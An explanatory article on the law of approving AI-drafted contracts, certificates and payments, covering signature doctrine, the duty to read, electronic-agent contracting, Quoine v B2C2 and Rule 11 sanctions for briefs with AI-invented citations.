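# Signing Without Knowing: Human Approval of AI-Drafted Documents and Actions

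## What does approving an AI-drafted document or action involve?

A person approves AI-drafted work by signing a document, clicking a button or otherwise signing off, which releases what an AI system has written or proposed. The system is usually an agent, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as email, files, payments or a code editor. Agents now draft contracts, court filings, regulatory certificates and software, and propose actions such as paying an invoice or deleting a database. This approval has legal and practical effects even when the approver does not know what the draft contains.

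The form of the approval matters little. Courts have accepted a name typed at the bottom of an email and a click on an "I accept" box as signatures, according to the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. *What is a Signature?* (Reed, 2000) discusses an English case in which a solicitor signed a bill with a rubber stamp. The court upheld the signature because the solicitor applied the stamp to authenticate the bill. On that reasoning, a click in an approval queue can be as valid as a handwritten signature.

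Suppose that a purchasing manager at a US company that imports bicycle helmets has ten minutes to clear three items that an agent has prepared:

- A supply contract. One clause obliges the company to indemnify the supplier, that is, to cover the supplier's losses, even when the supplier's own manufacturing defect has injured a cyclist.
- A certificate for the federal product-safety regulator, stating that this year's helmets passed their safety tests. The attached test report covers last year's model, and nobody has tested this year's.
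- The release of a payment to the supplier, into a bank account that the supplier has not used before.

All three drafts read well, but ten minutes is not much time to review them. The 452 in-house legal professionals surveyed for LegalOn's *The 2026 State of AI for In-House Legal* put the average review of a single contract at 3.1 hours. LegalOn sells software that promises to shorten that time, so the figure may be high, but even a much lower one would be well over ten minutes.

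### The three jobs of a signature

A signature's functions depend partly on the document. The United Nations guide to the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national legislation, gives two basic functions: identifying the author of a document and confirming that the author approved its content. A signature may also show that someone intends to be bound by a contract, endorses authorship of a text, or wishes to be associated with content that another person wrote. In Reed's similar account of English law, a signature is evidence of who signed, that they meant to sign, and that they adopt the contents. Neither account requires the signer to understand the document. A person can approve or adopt a text without having read it, which is why a signature on an unread document can have legal effect.

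For AI drafts it helps to separate three jobs, because an approver needs to know different things to do each of them properly.

Assent is agreeing to be bound by terms. Most of what the approver needs is in the document, although seeing what a clause could cost takes some legal and commercial background. The manager could find the indemnity by reading the contract, but would need some idea of what suppliers normally ask for to recognise that it is a bad one.

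Certification means vouching that a statement is true or that someone has checked it. The manager could understand every word of the helmet certificate without knowing whether it is true, because the evidence is in a laboratory's records. Under *15 USC 2063*, such a certificate must be based on a test of each product or on a reasonable testing programme. Under a neighbouring part of the U.S. Code, a shop that holds the certificate has a defence if the helmets break the safety rules, as long as the shop did not know that they did. A false certificate therefore also weakens checks further down the supply chain.

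Authorisation means releasing an action, such as a payment, a deletion or a code change. Reed describes a related, older practice in which British statutes often require a signature to validate an official act, such as an arrest warrant or the detention of a ship, particularly where the act would otherwise infringe someone's rights. The approver needs to know the current situation and how the action will change it. For a payment, this includes whether the helmets have arrived, who owns the account and whether the bank can get the money back. The payment order may be short and clear, but it won't contain this information.

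Under payment law, a payment order can bind a customer even if the person who released it did not understand it. The New York State Senate's text of *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a section of the Uniform Commercial Code that US states share, lets a customer and its bank agree on a security procedure for verifying that payment orders are authentic. An order that passes can then bind the customer "whether or not authorized", provided, among other conditions, that the procedure was commercially reasonable. The procedure tests whether the order came from the customer, but not whether the person who released it knew where the money was going.

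People often do several things with one signature. A manager who signs a contract agrees to its terms and, if it contains a statement of fact, also vouches for that statement. A programmer who approves a code change releases it and usually also vouches that they reviewed it.

### The ladder of mental elements

Reed quotes an English judge, Lord Justice Slade, as holding that "signature involves a mental element". Slade meant only the intention to adopt the document. Liability for a false or harmful document usually also depends on whether the signer knew of the fault, suspected it or should have noticed it. Lawyers use "mental element" for the state of mind a rule requires.

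The best-known scheme is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on. It has four levels, of which negligence is the lowest. A negligent person is unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk but should be aware of it, and the failure is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. (Negligence is usually easier to show in civil cases, where an ordinary lack of reasonable care is enough.) Recklessness is the next level and means consciously disregarding such a risk. The third is knowledge. A person knows a fact when aware that it exists, and knows a result when aware that it is practically certain to follow. Purpose is the highest level and means consciously trying to bring about the result.

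A higher rung on the ladder always satisfies a rule that requires a lower one, so a person who knew cannot escape a charge of recklessness by pointing out that they were certain. If a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental element, the default is recklessness or above. Ignorance or mistake is a defence only if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. "I never read it" may therefore be a defence to a charge that requires knowledge but not to one that requires negligence. Legislatures can also impose absolute liability, which makes the approver's state of mind irrelevant to guilt.

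### Four approvers

People who sign the same faulty draft can stand on different rungs. The table takes the helmet certificate and four versions of the manager.

| The manager who… | What happens | Likely mental element |
|---|---|---|
| read and understood | sees that nobody has tested this year's model, and signs | knowledge |
| read and misunderstood | mistakes last year's test report for this year's, and signs | negligence, or none if the mistake was reasonable |
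| did not read, and trusted the draft | assumes that the agent checked, and signs | usually negligence at most |
| did not read, and suspected a fault | recalls hearing that the tests had slipped, and signs without looking | recklessness, possibly knowledge |

Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The suspicious manager may therefore count as knowing.

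The manager who trusted the draft is the hardest to classify. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk that this particular certificate is false, and a manager who has seen hundreds of accurate certificates from the same agent may honestly and sensibly think that risk is low. A prosecutor could argue that signing unread is always reckless because almost everyone who works with AI agents knows they make mistakes, but that general knowledge does not seem to be enough. The argument is much stronger if the manager knew something specific, such as that the agent had no access to the laboratory's records.

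In the table, the manager who read carefully, found the problem and signed anyway is worse off than the one who never looked. If liability depended only on actual knowledge, an approver who meant to sign regardless would be safest not reading. Many rules reduce the advantage of not reading through constructive knowledge, which means the law treats a person as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed.

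Statutes differ on whether "knowledge" means only what a person actually knew or also what they should have known. In the Uniform Commercial Code, "knowledge" means actual knowledge only, while "notice" also covers facts that a person has reason to know from the circumstances (New York State Senate, *Notice; Knowledge*, 2014). Federal product-safety law is stricter on the certifier. Under the U.S. Code, issuing a false certificate is unlawful if the issuer "in the exercise of due care has reason to know" that it is false or misleading in a material respect. Civil penalties require a "knowing" violation, but for that purpose the Code defines "knowingly" to include what a reasonable person would have found out by taking due care to check. The maximum penalty is $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series of violations, before adjustments for inflation.

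A prison sentence of up to five years requires a knowing and wilful violation, and the wider definition of "knowingly" does not apply here. Individuals who knowingly and wilfully authorise a violation on a company's behalf face these criminal penalties personally. The manager who signs the helmet certificate on trust, when a glance at the attached report would have exposed the problem, could contribute to a civil penalty against the company, but a criminal case against the manager would be weak.

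### What AI drafting changes

People signed other people's drafts long before AI. Executives sign letters their secretaries wrote, and law firm partners sign briefs that junior lawyers researched. AI drafting differs in how much there is to sign, what the errors look like, and whom the approver can ask about the draft.

The volume of AI-drafted work is easiest to see in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code in May 2026, and that the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, and the company is an extreme case because it builds the tool it is measuring. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30%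 of their merged code in early 2026. AI use is also growing in legal work. Of 300 US in-house legal professionals surveyed for Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report*, 86% said their teams used generative AI for legal work in 2026, up from 52% in 2025, although these figures don't measure how much of the drafting the tools do.

As AI produces more drafts, people have more to approve, but their time does not grow to match. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Better drafts only partly solve this. Many of Anthropic's staff judge that Claude's code is now roughly as good as human code, but at the same error rate, eight times as much code contains eight times as many errors. Quick checks are also unreliable, since people stop few of the harmful actions that agents present in permission prompts, which ask them to allow one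 specific action.

The errors are also harder to spot. A junior who has not understood the law tends to write a brief that looks weak, which prompts an experienced partner to read more closely. AI drafts mostly lack this cue. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts, in civil-rights and certain other statutory cases. Using stylistic markers of AI writing, Cohen-Sasson estimated that AI-style drafting accounted for 13.9% of free-form complaints after ChatGPT's release, net of the share that the same markers had flagged before it. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints, against 53.6% of the rest, so polish was a poor guide to strength. The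 study does not show that AI drafting loses cases, because the markers cannot prove that any one person used AI, and people with weaker cases may be readier to use it.

In a contract, the error can be a single word, such as a "not" missing from an indemnity clause, and the sentence will read just as fluently without it. *Artificial Incompetence?*, a 2026 student note in the *Southern California Law Review*, points out that minor details can govern an agreement's legal meaning, so a small invention by the model can do real damage.

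The same note warns that a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT may be unable to explain to the client why a course of action is sensible. An approver can ask a human junior, "Did you see the test report for this model?" The junior remembers what they did and may lose their job for lying about it. An agent will answer too, but its reply is more generated text, which may not describe how the draft was produced and which the approver would also have to check. Agents do have one advantage over a junior's memory if the company has set them up to log every file they open. In the helmet case, the log would list one test report, dated last year.

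## Does a signature bind someone who has not read the contract?

In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, a capable adult who signs a document knowing that it is a contract is usually bound by all its terms, read or unread. Lawyers call this the duty to read, although nobody can sue a person for failing to read. The failure just doesn't excuse the signer from the terms. Most of the exceptions depend on what the other party did or knew, so they help the signer more when the other side's AI made the error than when the signer's own AI did.

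### The duty to read

A signature usually binds someone who has not read the contract. Students often learn this rule from the case of Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café in Llandudno, Wales, and bought a cigarette vending machine from a company called F Graucob. She signed the order form without reading it, and its small print excluded every warranty that the form did not state. The machine jammed, mechanics failed to fix it, and L'Estrange sued. She won in the county court, where the judge thought Graucob had not done enough to draw her attention to the clause, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 1934. Lord Justice Scrutton held that when a person signs a contract and there is no fraud or misrepresentation, "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not". Later legislation on unfair terms softened the rule for consumers, but courts still apply it between businesses.

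The High Court of Australia, in *Toll (FGCT) Pty Limited v Alphapharm Pty Limited* (2004), applied it to a manager much like the helmet importer's. The medical wholesaling company Richard Thomson hired the carrier Finemores to store and transport flu vaccine. The wholesaler's operations manager signed Finemores' credit application just below the words "Please read 'Conditions of Contract' (Overleaf) prior to signing", but did not read the conditions. The conditions relieved Finemores of liability for almost any loss or damage, and made the customer indemnify Finemores against claims by anyone else with an interest in the goods. Finemores then let two consignments get too cold, and the distributor Alphapharm won A$683,061.86 at trial.

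The High Court ordered Alphapharm to pay the money back. Nobody had rushed or tricked the manager, and because the contract was signed, Finemores did not have to prove that it had given adequate notice of the terms. The conditions also bound Alphapharm, which had signed nothing, because it had left Richard Thomson to make the arrangements without limiting the terms.

The rule rests on the objective theory of contract. A court asks what each party's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person in the other's position to believe, and disregards what either party privately thought. The judges in the vaccine case reasoned that by signing, a person represents to the other side that they have either read and approved the terms or are willing to take a chance on them. Finemores could not know which was true, and did not need to. Third parties, such as a bank that lends against a signed deed,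 also need to be able to rely on signatures without asking whether the signers read the document.

A business that relies on unsigned terms, such as those on the back of a parking ticket, has to show that it gave reasonable notice of them. Cripps (2026), an English law firm, applies this rule to online purchases, where the seller must bring its terms sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the contract forms. A user whose AI agent clicks through a website may therefore have more room to dispute the terms than someone who signed a contract.

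### Signing the wrong document

A signer can occasionally escape a contract by pleading *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed". Connell explains in *Not My Doctrine?* that the plea was originally for blind and illiterate people who, without being careless, relied on someone else's badly wrong explanation of a document. A successful plea makes the document void, even against innocent third parties, so courts rarely allow it.

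The leading case is the House of Lords' *Gallie v Lee* (1970), which lawyers usually call *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*. Rose Gallie, aged 78, agreed to give her house to her nephew so that he could raise money, on condition that she could go on living there. The nephew and his friend Lee brought her a document and told her it was the gift. She had broken her glasses and signed without reading it. The document sold her interest in the house to Lee, who mortgaged it for £2,000 and stopped paying. The lie made her deal with Lee voidable, according to the case summary *Saunders v Anglia Building Society (Gallie v Lee)*, so she needed the plea of *non est factum* ("it is not my deed") only against the building society that had lent the money. She lost because the plea requires a document essentially different from the one the signer had in mind, and Gallie had meant to transfer the house.

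The judges had little sympathy for people who can read but don't. Lord Reid observed that many people sign whatever a trusted adviser puts in front of them. He reasoned that they cannot use the plea because someone who never asked what a document was has no mistaken belief about it. *Contracts-Mistake-Non Est Factum-Error as to Identity of Parties*, a comment on the case in the *Alberta Law Review*, discusses the busy man who signs a pile of papers without reading them. He may be using his time sensibly, but he is still responsible for what he signs.

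That description fits most people who approve AI drafts. The plea might still help a blind manager whose screen-reading AI describes a personal guarantee as a delivery receipt, provided that relying on the AI was not careless. This is close to the situation the plea was invented for.

### The other ways out

The table below follows US law, where the usual reference is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. Courts often follow it but don't have to.

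| Way out | What the signer must show | Signer's own AI made the error | Other side's AI made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | the other side lied to get the signature | no, unless the other side exploited it by deceit | only if a person there knew of the falsehood or set the AI up to deceive |
| Misrepresentation | a false statement by the other side led to the signature | no, unless the other side knew of the error | yes, if the statement was important and the signer was justified in relying on it |
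| Non est factum | an excusable inability to understand a radically different document | almost never | almost never |
| Mistake | a wrong belief about something basic, whose risk the signer did not take | only if the other side had reason to know, or the result is unconscionable | more often, because the other side's fault may have caused the mistake |
| Unconscionability | usually an unfair bargaining process and grossly one-sided terms | rarely between businesses | rarely between businesses, more often for consumers |
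| Section 211(3) | the other side had reason to believe that the signer would refuse a standard-form term if they knew of it | possible, but the AI's error adds nothing | possible, if the AI put a bizarre term into the standard form |

Misrepresentation is the most promising defence against an error by the other side's AI, because an innocent misstatement can be enough. Suppose the supplier's AI writes in a cover note that the liability terms are unchanged, when its new draft adds the indemnity. The supplier could not easily disown the note. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own promises about refunds, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

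A false summary from the signer's own AI is much less useful as a defence. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a person who accepts an offer because a third party told them something false. The contract stands if the party making the offer neither knew of the falsehood nor took part in it. On that reasoning, an importer whose AI agent wrongly reports "no unusual terms" may have a complaint against the agent's vendor, but not a defence against the supplier.

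Section 211(3) of the Restatement removes the offending term and leaves the rest of the contract in place. According to the official comment, the other side should expect a refusal if, for example, the term is bizarre or oppressive, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. Courts have applied the section mostly to insurance policies. A supplier that adds a harsh but familiar indemnity to its form has a good argument that it had no reason to expect a refusal, since many buyers accept such a term.

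Mistake is harder to assess. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. Normally the hotel would have no reason to suspect an error. But if the agent left a note saying the guest was coming for the conference in Texas, the hotel arguably should have noticed.

English and Singaporean courts are stricter. At common law, the mistake must concern a term of the contract, and the other party must actually have known of it. In one English case, which the Singapore court followed, a company's employee settled a shipping claim after misdating the end of a ship's unloading by 11 days. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood because the date was a reason for agreeing to it and not one of its terms. A user whose agent puts the wrong price in a contract may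 therefore have a defence if the other side knew, but probably won't have one if the agent miscalculates what the goods are worth.

### Conscious ignorance

People who sign a contract without reading it usually fail the test for mistake, because the test excludes anyone who took the risk of being wrong. Under the Restatement, a person takes that risk if they know that their knowledge is limited but treat it as enough, which lawyers call conscious ignorance.

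A manager who reads the supply contract but misses the word "not" has a mistaken belief about what it says, whereas one who signs without reading knows there are terms they have not seen and accepts the risk that those terms are bad. If managers who had not read their contracts could plead mistake, they could keep the ones that went well and cancel the others.

A manager who has read in an AI summary that "the supplier bears liability for defects" holds a definite belief about the contract, unlike someone who signs knowing nothing about it. The supplier can reply that the manager knew it was only a summary, knew that agents make mistakes, and could have read the full text. I think the supplier would usually win that argument. Even if the supplier lost it, the manager would still have to show that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake or that the result was unconscionable. Conscious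 ignorance is also easier to prove than wilful blindness, because wilful blindness requires the signer to suspect a particular fact.

### Is it fair to enforce unread terms?

Scholars have objected for more than a century, mainly on behalf of consumers, to binding people to contracts they have not read. They argue that a person who clicks "I accept" on pages of standard terms has not meaningfully consented to them. Some would enforce only the terms that people notice and bargain over, such as price and quantity. Others would require separate consent to particular clauses.

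In the 2026 paper *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, Barnes replies that contract law has never required people to know every term. Barnes's examples include conscious ignorance, contracts that incorporate documents nobody has read, and purchases whose full terms arrive after the buyer has paid. Even the doctrine of unconscionability rests on the assumption that people don't read. Barnes concludes that the useful question is which terms the law should refuse to enforce, and that legislatures should answer it by regulating specific terms.

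Barnes is persuasive about what the law is, but the critics could accept every example as evidence of how widespread the problem has become. The case for enforcement is stronger for companies than for consumers. The importer could have paid a lawyer to read the contract or asked the supplier to change it, and saved money by doing neither. A consumer can rarely negotiate a phone company's terms, so reading them would achieve little. Barnes's remedy also offers little to a business whose agent has accepted a clause that is legal and common but bad for the business.

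### Terms that an agent accepted before anyone looked

An AI agent with authority to buy may accept terms that nobody at the company has signed or even opened. The High Court of Australia cites a similar case from 1878. A cattle owner sent a drover who could not read to put the animals on a train, and the drover signed the railway's contract. The court in that case treated the owner as if he had signed the contract himself without reading it, so its exclusion clause bound him.

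Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 US states have adopted, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or checked the terms they reached. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, Hoffman, a contracts scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes the official comment that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. He reads this as a rule of attribution that treats whatever the agent did as the deployer's own act, and adds that the federal E-SIGN Act says the same thing.

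The E-SIGN Act is more cautious. It stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it does not define when this is the case. UETA likewise leaves the terms of the contract, and most defences, to ordinary contract law. Still, a company that sets up an agent to buy things will struggle to argue that the purchases are not attributable to it.

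Under section 10 of UETA, if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can undo an error that the other would have caught by following it too. An individual can also undo an error made in dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 1 on a seller's website, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must give prompt notice and must not have benefited from the goods. Stern and Greenwood treat this second rule as a powerful protection for people whose shopping agents buy the wrong thing, and note that contracts cannot remove it. But the rule does not obviously cover an error by the buyer's own agent, and it does not apply to companies.

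Some scholars argue that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reports that Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, calls agentic AI "an instrumentality" that its user deploys. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) also treats it as software, and uses agency law mainly to identify problems for engineers to solve. A federal appeals court took a compatible approach in a case about website access rather than contracts. It held that a person who directs an AI agent into a password-protected site is responsible for the access (PYMNTS, *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers*, 2026).

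When a human employee exceeds their authority, the company can sometimes refuse the deal. If the AI is only a tool, the company could be worse off, because the AI's purchase is the company's own act.

### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known judgment on contracts between machines comes from Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, used an algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, to be used when there were too few other orders to calculate a normal price. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's platform reduced the number of orders and caused its software to force-close the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. The software bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. Asia Law Network puts that price at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades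 the next day, although completed trades were irreversible under its own terms, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that the trades were binding because the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the contracts. The judges also considered whose knowledge would have counted if the mistake had been about a term. Neither party had been aware of the trades as they happened, so the court looked at the programmer's knowledge from when he wrote the code until the contract was formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he set the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and the majority agreed.

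The majority added that the parties had chosen to trade this way without bargaining for a right to review the contracts, and that a court should not give them one afterwards. So a company that wants a day to check its agent's purchases can ask for that right in its agreements with suppliers.

Lord Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He noted that B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. Since nobody had relied on the trades in the meantime, he would have let Quoine undo them. I think his test suits AI agents better. The majority's test depends on the software being deterministic, which means that it always produces the same output from the same input, so the programmer's intentions explain the result. But nobody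 at an importer decides in advance which sentences a language model will accept. A court could instead consider what the person who configured the agent intended, but that person may never have thought about indemnities.

### Twelve thousand purchases in a weekend

Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, offer a harder example. A company gives a procurement agent broad authority. Over one weekend, the agent makes 12,000 purchases from hundreds of suppliers and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring the company to indemnify the suppliers. On Monday, staff accept the goods, ship them on and pay the invoices as usual.

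Under UETA, the contracts can form even though no human reviewed them. Mistake is a weak defence because the error was in the company's own settings and the suppliers had no obvious reason to suspect it. The company's best argument is that the agent had no authority to accept the clause. The company can make this argument only if a court applies the rules for human agents, and it must also overcome the appearance of authority it gave the agent.

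Even if it succeeds, the company may have adopted the contracts on Monday through ratification, which means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards, for example by keeping its benefits. Ratification covers the whole transaction, so the company cannot keep the goods and reject the indemnity. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, and nobody knew about the clause. Hoffman says that this defence "runs straight into willful blindness". I think conscious ignorance is the more natural objection. Under the Restatement of agency law, ignorance of the facts protects only a person who was unaware of that ignorance, and on Monday the company knew that it had 12,000 contracts nobody had read. The company could reply that it reasonably believed its settings had ruled out such clauses. It can no longer rely on that belief once someone finds the clause, and paying further invoices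 without protest would strengthen the suppliers' case.

No one could have read all 12,000 contracts on Monday morning. At the 3.1 hours per contract that in-house lawyers reported to LegalOn, one lawyer would need about 18 years. But there were only hundreds of suppliers, and many of them probably use the same terms for every order. Reading each supplier's terms once, before giving the agent permission to buy from it, would have taken a few months' work at most.

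### Should the law enforce agreements between machines?

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, thinks that agreements between language models show what is wrong with taking the objective theory literally. If one model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies, "You got a deal!", the exchange looks like a contract to an observer. But Toomey argues that neither model means anything by its words, and that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting their reliance, don't apply to models. He concludes that outward signs matter only as evidence of what people actually intended.

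Hoffman largely agrees with the theory but doubts that it will decide many real cases, because models rarely trade widgets with no connection to anyone's business. In the cases that reach court, a company will have deployed the agent, and a supplier may already have shipped the goods. Toomey argues that in such cases the humans agreed in advance to accept the machine's output. Hoffman objects that companies often authorise an agent without agreeing to anything like the particular transaction. He also cites UETA and argues that if "my agent did it, not me" were a defence, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what those agents did.

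Hoffman's view is more convincing for commercial purchases, because the supplier's reliance is a good reason to enforce the contract regardless of what the buyer's agent meant. Toomey's theory also helps careless signers less than it might seem to, because a manager who signs an unread contract does have a relevant intention, which is to accept whatever it says.

### The manager's supply contract

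The indemnity in the helmet contract will therefore probably bind the importer if the manager signs and has authority to buy. Why the manager did not read the contract makes little difference. Even if the importer's own agent wrote the clause, or failed to flag it in the supplier's form, the supplier can rely on the signature unless the supplier knew or should have known that something had gone wrong.

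The importer has a better case if it can show that the two companies had already agreed different terms. Suppose their emails say that the importer will *not* cover manufacturing defects, and the agent drops the "not" when it drafts the contract. A court can correct a document that fails to record what both sides had agreed, usually even if the importer did not read it carefully. The importer would need clear evidence, so it should keep the emails and the drafts. If the supplier's AI made the change and described the draft as unchanged, the importer can plead misrepresentation instead.

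Without evidence of this kind, the importer can only argue about what the clause means. Many US courts require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so a vaguely drafted indemnity might not cover a cyclist's injury from a badly made helmet. A fluent AI draft may well be clear enough to cover it. The manager can object most easily before signing, while the supplier still wants the order.

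## What does a signer promise when certifying that a document is true?

A person who certifies a document usually promises that its statements are true as far as they know and that they have checked enough to say so. The second promise makes it riskier to certify a document unread than to sign a contract unread. The law allows a manager to take a chance on the supply contract's terms by signing it unread. But a manager who signs the helmet certificate unread is vouching for tests they know nothing about, which is misleading even if the helmets turn out to be safe.

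US courts have defined this duty most fully for court filings. Since 2023, they have applied it to hundreds of lawyers whose AI-drafted briefs cited nonexistent cases or misdescribed real ones.

### Rule 11, clause by clause

Rule 11 of the federal *Rules of Civil Procedure* covers complaints, motions and most other papers that people file in US federal civil cases. Under Rule 11(a), a lawyer must sign each paper, or the party must if they have no lawyer. Rule 11(b) lists what a person certifies by presenting the paper. There are four statements, all to the best of the person's knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

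- Rule 11(b)(1): the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side or running up its costs.
- Rule 11(b)(2): the legal arguments follow existing law or make a non-frivolous case for changing it. A brief that relies on an invented case fails here.
- Rule 11(b)(3): the factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, if the paper says which claims those are.
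- Rule 11(b)(4): any denials of the other side's facts rest on the evidence, or reasonably on belief or a lack of information. A lawyer whose agent denies every allegation by default could easily breach this clause.

A person presents a paper by "signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it", so clicking "file" on a court's website is enough. A lawyer who learns that a case is fake but keeps relying on it before the judge breaks the rule at that point, even if the original filing was a reasonable mistake.

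The current rule does not mention reading, but until 1993 it said that a signature certified that the signer had read the paper. The advisory committee that drafts the rules removed those words because the other duties "obviously require" reading. Lawyers must also read more than the brief itself. A federal appeals court has held that they must at least read the authorities they rely on, because they cannot otherwise be sure that the law supports their arguments.

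Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a lawyer who signs a paper without checking it breaks the rule if the paper turns out to be sound. *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994) upheld sanctions against lawyers who had copied another lawyer's complaint without investigating it, reasoning that signing without an inquiry breaks the rule even if the complaint proves sound. The appeals court that covers California held in *In re Keegan* (1996) that a judge cannot punish a lawyer solely for failing to investigate a well-founded complaint. The first view fits the wording better, because the rule makes the inquiry part of what the signer certifies. The disagreement seldom matters in practice, since few people investigate how a lawyer prepared an accurate brief.

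The standard is objective, and ordinary negligence, on the *Model Penal Code*'s scale of culpability, is usually enough to violate it. Judge Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, quoted an earlier ruling that courts may sanction lawyers "for what they should have known, not just what they knew". The advisory committee wanted to end what it called the "empty-head pure-heart" defence for patently frivolous arguments. But it also told judges to avoid hindsight and to consider how much time the signer had and whether they depended on a client or another lawyer for information. These allowances help a lawyer who believed a client's plausible story much more than one who submitted a fake citation, because anyone can look up a citation in a minute or two.

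Rule 11 also lets people correct mistakes. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion and then wait 21 days before filing it, and cannot file it if the other side withdraws or corrects the paper in that time. This protection does not apply when the judge raises the problem first.

### Who is responsible for the signature?

A signer cannot pass the duty to someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* (1989), reasoned that a lawyer who signs a paper represents that they have applied their own judgment to it, so a trusted partner's check is no substitute. The Court therefore allowed sanctions only against the individual who had signed, not the law firm.

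The 1993 revision reversed the part about firms. A firm is now jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, "absent exceptional circumstances", but the signer's own duty remains. Good policies may help the firm more than the signer. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm with a written AI policy and a training programme that had reached over 200 staff. The judge did not sanction the firm, but ordered the lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee to pay $2,500 himself. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he had "corrected" it by deleting the quotation marks and left its misstatements about the cases in place.

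Courts have begun to ask for these policies. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a January 2026 brief that contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. According to LexBlog's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), the court cited Delaware's own rule on law firms' responsibility and ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain under oath how they had used AI and what written policies the firm had at the time.

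Clients can be responsible too. *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991) involved a publisher that planted small errors, called seeds, in its trade directories to catch copiers. The publisher asked a court for an emergency order against a competitor, claiming that the competitor's directory contained ten seeds. The publisher's president signed the application. The judge's law clerk then spent an hour telephoning the businesses and found that nine of the ten listings were correct. An employee had compiled the list of seeds by comparing the directory with old questionnaires, and had assumed that the questionnaires were right. The trial judge dismissed the case and ordered the publisher to pay $13,865.66. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that a client who signs must first make a reasonable inquiry, and noted that clients are often better placed than their lawyers to check the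 facts.

The decision is a weaker precedent now because the revised Rule 11(b), adopted two years later, took the publisher's reading of "party" as "unrepresented party", which the Court had called unnatural. A client who has a lawyer therefore no longer makes the Rule 11(b) certification by signing. A judge can still sanction a client who is responsible for a violation, and can fine that client for baseless factual claims but not for frivolous legal arguments, which are the lawyer's responsibility.

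### Lawyers who signed AI-drafted briefs

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known AI case, the lawyer who signed the brief had not drafted it. A passenger had sued an airline, claiming that a serving cart injured his knee. One lawyer at a New York firm researched the brief with ChatGPT, which invented several cases. He was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed the brief, without reading any of the cases in it. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the airline and the court questioned them.

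England has no direct equivalent of Rule 11, but its lawyers have a professional duty not to mislead the court. The High Court considered two AI cases together in *Ayinde* in June 2025. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim against a bank had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

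Contempt of court, which can lead to prison, requires a worse state of mind than carelessness. The judges thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, because she had either cited fake cases deliberately or been untruthful about using AI. They chose not to start proceedings against her. They found no grounds for proceedings against the solicitor, who had not realised the cases were fake. They warned that in future they would ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent fake citations.

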